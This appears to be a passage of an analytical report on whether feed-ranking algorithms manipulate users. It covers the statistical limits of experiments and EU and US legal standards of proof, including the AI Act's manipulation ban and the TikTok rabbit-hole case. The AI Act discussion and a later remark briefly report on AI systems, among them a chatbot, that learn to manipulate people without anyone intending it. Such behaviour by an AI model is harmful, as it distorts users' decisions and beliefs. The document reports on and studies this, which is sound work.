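An average effect of 0.02 standard deviations could reflect an effect of 0.02 on everyone, or of 0.2 on one person in ten and none on the rest. The second pattern is plausible because people's feeds differ widely. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) estimates that political posts made up about 12% of what 18- to 24-year-olds could see from their pages and groups, compared with 25% for people over 65. Nyhan and colleagues found that about a fifth of American Facebook users got more than three quarters of what they saw from like-minded sources.

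The researchers could have detected an effect concentrated in one tenth of their sample if they had known which tenth to examine. That tenth would be about 2,300 people, enough to detect an effect on affective polarisation of roughly 0.06 standard deviations, so an effect of 0.2 should have been easy to see. But if the vulnerable tenth were, say, recently divorced people who scroll at night, the researchers could not have identified them from the characteristics they examined.

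When researchers test dozens of groups, at least one will usually show an effect by chance. Before believing a subgroup finding, a reader should check that the researchers named the group in advance, corrected for the number of groups they tested, and defined the group by something they measured before the experiment. If they instead compare people who followed new activists during the experiment with people who didn't, the algorithm may have influenced who is in each group.

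The researchers also need to test the difference between groups. Suppose an effect is 6 points among Republicans and 2 among Democrats, each with a standard error of 2.5. Only the Republican result is significant, but the difference of 4 points has a standard error of 3.5, so it could easily be due to chance. Similarly, two of the rankings in the trial by Stray and colleagues promoted constructive posts. Only the one that also demoted outrage had a significant effect on polarisation, but the two results were not statistically distinguishable.

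Detecting a difference in effect between two halves of a sample takes about four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size. The apparent concentration of X's effects among Republicans and independents is therefore only tentative. Replicating it in a new, larger sample would be more convincing than any further analysis of the old one.

### Effects through friends and over years

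Even a very large experiment can miss effects that reach users through other people. Suppose that being on the algorithm changes a user's hostility score by d points, and having all her friends on it changes the score by another s points:

change in score = d × (1 if she is on the algorithm, 0 if not) + s × (share of her friends on it)

If researchers assign individuals at random, people in both groups have about the same share of friends on the algorithm, so the second term cancels and the experiment measures only d. If d is 1 and s is 2, the estimate will be 1 point, but switching the algorithm on for the whole platform would change scores by 3. If the effect through friends is negative, the experiment will overstate the total.

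Stray and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't estimate these wider effects. They expect the effects to strengthen their result, because related experiments found that less polarised people like and share less polarising posts.

A change that applies to a whole country could reveal more, because it would affect friends together and give local creators a reason to adapt. Hutchinson (2026), in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, suggests that the Australian government's move to make chronological feeds the default may serve as a trial for other markets. But there would be no randomly assigned control country to compare with Australia, and many posts that Australians read would still come from people writing for algorithmic feeds elsewhere.

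If an algorithm shifts an attitude by 0.01 standard deviations every month, the long-run effect depends on how much of the accumulated change lasts from one month to the next.

| Share that lasts each month | Effect after three months | Effect after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.018 | 0.02 |
| 90% | 0.027 | 0.10 |
| 100% | 0.030 | 0.60 |

These cases would be hard to tell apart in a three-month experiment, even though the effect after five years is thirty times as large in the last as in the first. Stray and colleagues think their six-month study probably captured the full effect, because industry experience suggests that users adjust to a new ranking in about three months. That may be true of how people use a site, but it is less clear that their feelings about a political party settle as quickly.

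There is evidence that small changes to a ranking add up, at least in their effect on what people see. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) analysed 5.2 million posts by 40 American news organisations and almost 7.9 billion reactions to them. It concludes that a series of changes made news much less visible, and that some of them may have been too small to detect individually.

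### Does ranking change what everyone can read?

Someone who switches to a chronological feed still reads posts written for algorithmic feeds. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* notes that the Meta experiment on chronological feeds left out this indirect influence. Clementson (2026) makes it central to *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*. He argues that ranking gives some messages more reach, people who post learn which ones spread, and the supply of messages gradually changes for everyone. He calls ranking a "selection environment", and thinks this explains how mixed findings on short-term persuasion can coexist with serious risks.

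The argument is a sound criticism of what experiments can measure. If ranking has made the whole supply of posts angrier, both groups in an experiment are reading angrier posts, and comparing them won't reveal the change. How much this matters depends on whether creators respond to the ranking.

Publishers and political parties have an incentive to post divisive content. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* examined 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts and found that mentioning the other political side predicted sharing better than any other feature it tested. The associated increase in shares was 4.8 times as large as the increase for negative emotional language. After Facebook changed its ranking in 2018 to favour interaction between users, its own researchers reported that publishers and political parties were shifting their posts towards outrage and sensationalism.

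Counts of political posts are less consistent. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* used earlier trends to predict how many political posts roughly 17,000 pages and groups would have published without three changes to Facebook's ranking. In the year after Facebook began favouring posts from friends and family in June 2016, the pages and groups published 4.2% more than predicted. But there was a presidential election five months after the change, and predictions based on earlier years may have underestimated how much people would post about it.

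After the 2018 change, the volume of political posts differed from the prediction by less than 1%, but their share of all posts rose by 15.5% in the first year. Total posting must therefore have fallen by about 13% relative to the prediction, with nearly all of the drop in posts on other subjects. So the mix of posts may have become more political because there were fewer posts about other things. We can't tell from these counts whether the political posts became angrier.

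News organisations seem to have been less responsive. The study of news visibility suggests they kept posting about as much even as reactions to their posts fell. That makes sense if posting a link takes a newspaper almost no effort, and it suggests that creators don't always adjust to what the ranking rewards.

Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio's *Ranking for engagement* models a different feedback loop, between the ranking and its users. In the model, a click adds 1 to a post's popularity, and a click followed by a like or share adds 1 + η, where η is a weight the platform chooses. Suppose a moderate post gets ten clicks and one share, and an extreme post gets eight clicks and four shares. With η at 0, the moderate post leads 10 to 8, but with η at 1, the extreme post leads 12 to 11. Because people with extreme views like and share more, a higher η promotes extreme posts, which then get more clicks.

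Surveys in Italy and the United States fit the model. Germano and colleagues report that Facebook's 2018 change contributed to ideological extremism and affective polarisation. They compared changes among people more and less exposed to Facebook or the internet, but people weren't randomly assigned to those groups, so something else in 2018 may have affected them differently. The model also keeps the mix of available posts fixed, so it supports the idea that a platform-wide change can polarise people, but not Clementson's claim that creators adapt.

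*CHASE* (2026) simulates creators who repeatedly rewrite documents to rank higher with a fixed language-model ranker. Over 20 rounds, the features that raised a document's rank became less closely aligned with independently judged quality, and control experiments showed that rewriting alone did not explain this. But the size and pattern of the changes varied considerably between the six subject areas, and the simulation concerns AI-based search rather than social feeds.

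This evidence makes it likely that ranking influences what some creators post, but not that the influence is large. A platform could test for this influence by giving randomly chosen creators' angrier posts less reach for some months and checking whether those creators began to write differently.

Evidence about creators still wouldn't show that any of their readers had been manipulated. Törnberg (2026), in *Do We Need a Distributive Politics of Attention?*, argues that the large exposure studies measured the wrong thing, because media affect politics less by changing what citizens think than by changing how politicians compete to be heard. If he is right, recommenders could do a lot of political damage while manipulating hardly any readers. Politicians' behaviour would change most, and a politician who posts more insults because insults get attention is responding to a reason, though a bad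 one.

### Can many tiny shifts manipulate anyone?

The polarisation effect in the trial by Stray and colleagues was 0.027 standard deviations, enough to move about 1.1% of people past the midpoint. They compare the accompanying 1.5-degree change in feelings towards the parties to about two and a half years of the average rise in American polarisation. If a recommender produced a shift of the same size in the harmful direction among the 231 million Americans who used Facebook each month in late 2020, about 2.5 million people would cross the midpoint, but nobody could identify which people they were.

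A sceptic can say that none of the people who crossed the midpoint were manipulated. Whether a belief is manipulated depends on how it arose, and ordinary influences such as upbringing, friends and the news explain nearly all of what these people believe. They were already close to the midpoint, and a bad week at work might have had the same effect.

The obvious reply is that there can be victims even if we can't identify them. Someone who takes one cent from each of a million bank accounts has stolen $10,000, even if no customer notices. If the view is a yes-or-no one and each person would always give the same answer under a given feed, the lower bound means that at least p₁ − p₀ of users hold the view only because of the algorithm.

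That guarantee is weaker if people's responses are partly a matter of chance. The algorithm may have raised every user's chance of adopting the view from 45% to 49.7%, in which case there may be no fact about which users would have adopted it anyway. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) extends the mathematics to such cases, where the assumption that nobody was pushed the other way becomes one that nobody's chance fell. In this example, the algorithm would have influenced everyone slightly, and it would be misleading to single out 4.7% of users as its victims.

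The reply is right that a small influence can still be manipulative, but the comparison with theft assumes manipulation, which still has to be shown. Taking even a cent without permission is theft, but a small change of mind may be reasonable. If 2.5 million people crossed the midpoint because they read something true and relevant, the recommender did not manipulate them.

It is very hard to check whether a small effect depends on the strength of the evidence in the posts. About 3,500 people are enough to detect a shift from 45% to 49.7%, but researchers would need about 56,000 to find out whether the shift would be half as large if the posts contained weaker evidence.

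## What the law requires as proof

Many legal rules concern what a recommender does or is likely to do, so a regulator can act against one without a large experiment measuring its effect on users. Proof of what the system did to a particular person matters mainly when that person sues. A regulator could therefore win a case over how YouTube recommends videos even if a user lost a claim for damages over the same recommendations.

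### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, comes closest to a direct ban on manipulation by software. The Act's definition of an AI system includes software that infers from its inputs how to generate recommendations, so a feed's ranking models can fall under it. A company breaks the rule only if every element in the table is present. The middle column follows the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (2025), which explain how the EU's executive body interprets the ban but don't bind the courts.

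| Element | How the Commission reads it | Is evidence about users necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| A company markets, supplies or uses an AI system | Both the developer and a business that uses the system can be liable | No |
| The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | The system may have learned the technique without anyone intending it | Partly, because people differ in what they can notice or resist |
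| The objective or the effect is to materially distort behaviour | Either is enough, but the influence has to be substantial | Only to show an effect |
| The distortion appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision | The loss of ability has to be substantial | Yes |
| People take a decision they would not otherwise have taken | A likely effect is enough | Yes, in comparison with a baseline |
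| Significant harm results, or is reasonably likely to | This depends on severity, scale, duration and how vulnerable the people are | Yes, or good grounds for a forecast |

The word "purposefully" seems to require intent, but the Commission reads it mostly as a description of the technique. A technique qualifies if it is designed to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy, or "objectively" aims to. The ban also covers systems that learn to manipulate without any human wanting them to, and here the Commission cites Carroll and colleagues' paper on manipulation by AI systems. Manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental" is exempt, provided the company took suitable precautions against significant harm. YouTube could argue that Ruth's belief was incidental if the videos ranked well because people watched them, not because people believed them.

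The influence doesn't have to be hidden. The Commission includes techniques that people know about but can't control or resist, so the ban could cover the case of Marianne, who resented the Left more after browsing Twitter even though she understood why.

The Commission considers a decision informed if people understand their options, the risks and benefits, and how the system might affect their own behaviour. Few people who open a feed know much about those effects. This lack of knowledge can't be enough for a breach, because the technique must have reduced their ability to make an informed decision, and someone who never knew how the ranking works has not lost that knowledge. Experiments that vary the quality of evidence would be more useful here, since they could reveal a substantial loss of that ability.

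The Act's wording applies "reasonably likely" only to the harm. Read strictly, it requires that somebody actually took a decision they would not otherwise have taken. The Commission is more lenient and says that a distortion need not have fully happened if there is enough evidence that the system can produce it. This evidence can include existing scientific knowledge and information about the system's real-life effects. The causal link has to be "plausible", which is a much weaker requirement than researchers in this field try to meet with their experiments. Influences outside the system that the company could not have foreseen or controlled don't count, so if Ruth's relatives convinced her that the election was stolen, her belief would not be evidence against YouTube.

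Significant harm is probably the hardest element to prove for a feed. In one of the Commission's examples, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. The ban doesn't apply because the health benefit outweighs the temporary discomfort. In another, a music platform infers users' moods and picks songs to match, while avoiding too many depressing ones. This is also lawful, because serious harm is unlikely. So the Act permits some manipulation. Ruth would need to have suffered something worse than a false belief, although the Commission allows regulators to consider cumulative effects, the number of people affected and wider harm to society.

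The guidelines also give an example of a recommender that persuades lawfully by making personalised recommendations "based on transparent algorithms and user preferences and controls". This example is too generous if publishing the code and adding some settings is enough to qualify. A user who reads X's code learns why a post ranked highly, but not whether the post is true. The example makes more sense if the user's stated preferences determine the ranking.

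A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission infers from these penalties that the ban should be interpreted narrowly. A narrow ban is poorly suited to a recommender that changes many people slightly, because a shift of a few hundredths of a standard deviation is hard to call substantial. A regulator would have a better case if it could show that the small average shift came from a large effect on an identifiable group, such as teenagers with eating disorders.

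### The average consumer

The Commission takes the meaning of "materially distort" from the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. The directive prohibits misleading and aggressive practices that cause, or are likely to cause, the average consumer to take a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have taken. Because likely effects are enough, a regulator doesn't have to prove that anybody's behaviour changed. The directive also doesn't require significant harm, and it blacklists some practices as unfair in all circumstances, with no need to examine their effects.

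A likely effect is easier to prove than an effect on a particular person. Suppose an online shop randomly shows a false countdown clock to half its visitors. Of those who see it, 26% buy, compared with 20% of the others. With enough visitors, this is excellent evidence that the clock can change a decision to buy. But Nadia, who saw the clock and bought a lamp, may be one of the 20 in every 100 who would have bought anyway. From these figures alone, we can conclude only that there is at least a 23% chance (6 ÷ 26) that she bought because of the clock. That minimum is far below "more likely than not". A regulator can ban the clock without working out which buyers it influenced, and can do so before anyone else buys.

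The average consumer in law is not a statistical average, so the shop can't defend the clock by showing that as many as 94 of every 100 visitors did the same as they would have done without it. The Commission explains that authorities and courts use their own judgement about how a reasonably well-informed and observant person would typically react, and don't have to show that a particular percentage of people changed their decision. In the *Compass Banca* case of 2024, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that such a person's decisions may still be affected by cognitive biases. The test is convenient for regulators, but two courts could look at the same experiment and disagree about what is typical.

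An average user is also an odd benchmark for software that treats every user differently. A feed might be harmless to most users but have learned how to keep others awake at night. Under the AI Act, the Commission would let authorities consider specific individuals when the influence is highly personalised. Investigators would then need much more evidence about those people, so they would lose part of the advantage of a test based on likely effects.

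The directive is also limited to commerce. Believing that an election was stolen is not a transactional decision, and neither is voting. But continuing to use a service may be one. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) reports that the planned act would write that interpretation into law. Consumer law could therefore apply to the hours Ruth spent watching but not to what she came to believe.

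The Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. It would replace the directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) quotes the proposal's ban on online interfaces designed or operated in a way "that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". Because of the word "likely", regulators would not have to prove that anyone was actually deceived. Breaking any of the proposal's specific digital rules would count as unfair in itself, and the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

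The planned law would require companies to give people effective ways to turn off features such as autoplay and infinite scroll. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser to the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects that the proposal leaves too much of the work to users. The screen-time experiment gives some support to both sides, since most people used the tool for limiting their use, but with guidance from the researchers. When the proposal appeared, the European Parliament and the member states had not yet taken a position, and its rules would not apply until a year after it became law.

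### Platform law and the TikTok cases

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) prohibits online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or that otherwise materially distort or impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. But it doesn't apply to practices that the consumer directive or data protection law already covers, which greatly limits its use. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog describes the proposed Digital Fairness Act as closing this gap. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under the DSA, partly because it judged X's paid blue check marks to be deceptive under Article 25. That finding concerned a label on accounts, not the ranking of posts.

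The Commission has relied more on Articles 34 and 35 when acting against recommenders. These articles require the largest platforms to assess the systemic risks of their design and take effective measures against them. The risks include harm to elections, public debate, minors and people's mental well-being. A platform can break these rules by failing to investigate a risk properly, even if no one can show that it led to harm.

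The Commission made three sets of preliminary findings against TikTok in 2026. The first, in February, criticised the app's addictive design. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the Commission thought rewarding users with endless new videos could push them into "autopilot mode", which is close to the idea that manipulation bypasses reason. TikTok called these findings "categorically false". The second set, in July, concerned the protection of minors.

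The third, on 6 November, dealt with the recommender itself. The European Commission objected that the more someone interacts with one kind of video, the more videos like it the feed recommends, which can be harmful when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). Officials described this as the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*).

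Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, examines the evidence in TikTok's risk report. The company's main safeguard is software that avoids showing many similar videos in a row on permitted subjects that could do harm through repetition. To support its claim that the remaining risk was only "medium", TikTok cited figures on the removal of videos that broke its rules. The safeguard applies to videos that don't break the rules, so these figures don't measure whether it works. TikTok also reported how many people had adopted its user controls, but not whether the controls changed what they saw.

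Isola considers a safeguard effective if it reduces how often, and for how long, the feed serves people harmful sequences of videos. This is a sensible test, and bots or platform logs could provide the evidence. But it measures only exposure, so TikTok could fail the test, and a regulator could close the case, without anyone having established whether viewers became sadder.

The remedies the Commission wants are also directed at the system. Chan (2026) reports in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* that they include giving more weight to users' explicit preferences and no longer relying on viewing time. TikTok rejects the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate" and can still respond before a final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of its annual revenue.

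### Researchers' access to the data

Article 40 of the DSA could produce better evidence about users. It allows approved researchers to apply, through a national regulator, for internal data from the largest platforms. Their research must help explain systemic risks in the EU or assess the measures against them. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and keep the data secure. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request if it doesn't have the data, or if releasing it would endanger security or trade secrets. Platforms must also give qualifying researchers access to data that is already public. The fine against X was partly for failing to do so.

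The detailed rules for internal data took effect in October 2025. They include the results of A/B tests, in which platforms randomly give users different versions of a feature, among the data that researchers might request. These results may be the most valuable data because they could show the effects of a ranking change on millions of people, including effects too small for outside researchers to detect.

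But platforms mostly run such tests to measure engagement, and giving researchers access to data doesn't oblige platforms to run new tests or survey users about their beliefs. A researcher might learn that a new ranking kept people watching for four more minutes a day, but not whether they believed what they watched. Researchers could recruit users who agree to answer surveys, then match their answers to the platform's records of which version each user had. If the platform had assigned the versions at random, the researchers would have a proper experiment on beliefs without having to alter anyone's feed.

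### The Los Angeles verdict

ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) describes the case of Kaley, a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had made her mental health problems worse. In March 2026, after a five-week trial, a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a "substantial factor" in harming her. It awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. TikTok and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, had settled before the trial.

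Under California's standard jury instructions, a substantial factor is one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it doesn't have to be the only cause. This suits a claim that social media made existing problems worse, because the jury can accept that much of the plaintiff's suffering had other causes and still find the companies liable. The jury doesn't have to estimate the size of the companies' contribution, which an experiment would measure.

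Kaley's lawyers concentrated on features such as autoplay, which they argued could lead people to use the platforms for longer and less intentionally. They had a legal reason to focus on design, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects American platforms from liability for what other people post. The companies' lawyers repeatedly asked whether the evidence came too close to what the law protects. But focusing on design makes causation more complicated. If a girl would have watched for four hours a day with autoplay and three and a half without it, autoplay caused only the extra half hour, and what she saw in that time depended on the ranking and on what people had posted.

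A jury doesn't give reasons, so we can't tell from the verdict which evidence about Kaley was decisive. The verdict also doesn't establish that the platforms manipulated her, because negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, and a carelessly designed product can harm people without influencing their decisions. Punitive damages are more relevant to whether the companies behaved manipulatively, since California requires malice, oppression or fraud, but that finding doesn't establish how Kaley came to make her choices.

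In early June, the trial judge refused to order a new trial, and both companies filed notices of appeal in July. According to ABC News, the verdict could influence thousands of similar lawsuits. Even if it survives the appeals, it will not settle causation for the other plaintiffs, each of whom has a different history.

### Should the law require intent?

The best reason for the law not to require proof of intent is that a recommender can learn to influence people in harmful ways that nobody planned. If the law did require it, a company could protect itself by never investigating what its recommender had learned. Regulators would also have to depend on internal emails, and careful employees soon stop putting incriminating statements in them.

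The argument for requiring proof of intent is fairness. Any service that millions of people use will have bad effects on some of them, and it seems harsh to fine a company for manipulation when it neither wanted those effects nor could have foreseen them. The Commission's exception for incidental behaviour partly answers this objection. It depends on the company's precautions rather than its intentions, so a company that knows about an effect and does nothing can't easily call it incidental.

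A compromise is to look for intent in the software's behaviour. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Moreira Tomei and Gorman, 2023) recommended this while the Act was still a draft. It cites a test in which a system aims at an outcome if it could have acted differently, can recognise when the outcome occurs, predicts that its action will lead to it, and gains from it. A typical feed meets all four conditions for getting Ruth to watch another video. It probably doesn't meet them for convincing her that the election was stolen, because it records what she watches and not what she believes. The test would therefore miss the change that matters most to her.

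Franklin and colleagues also wanted the Act to cover preferences as well as behaviour, because a system might change what people want now but affect what they do only much later. The final text still refers to behaviour, although the Commission's guidelines mention the formation of opinions and beliefs.

### Should it require proof of an effect?

Without such a requirement, regulators may ban harmless designs. A regulator who judged systems by appearance would probably have been wrong about both the YouTube bots and the chatbot that used extra manipulative tactics on policy questions.

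Platforms hold most of the data and control the experiments, so a strict standard of proof would reward the platforms that reveal least. The Commission notes that a system's opacity may affect the conclusion about causation, but doesn't specify whether it should count for or against the company. Some effects may also take years to appear, or may spread from users to their friends, and by the time anyone could prove them, there might be no unaffected group left for comparison.

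It seems reasonable to require less proof when the remedy is cheap and easy to reverse. Making a platform offer an autoplay switch costs little even if the feared effect does not exist. A fine of 7% of turnover, or a finding that a company injured a particular person, needs much stronger evidence. Regulators could also make the largest platforms test major ranking changes on randomly chosen users and measure more than engagement. Someone independent would need to set the baseline and the outcomes beforehand, because a company that chose them afterwards could easily find a comparison in which its recommender appeared to have no effect.
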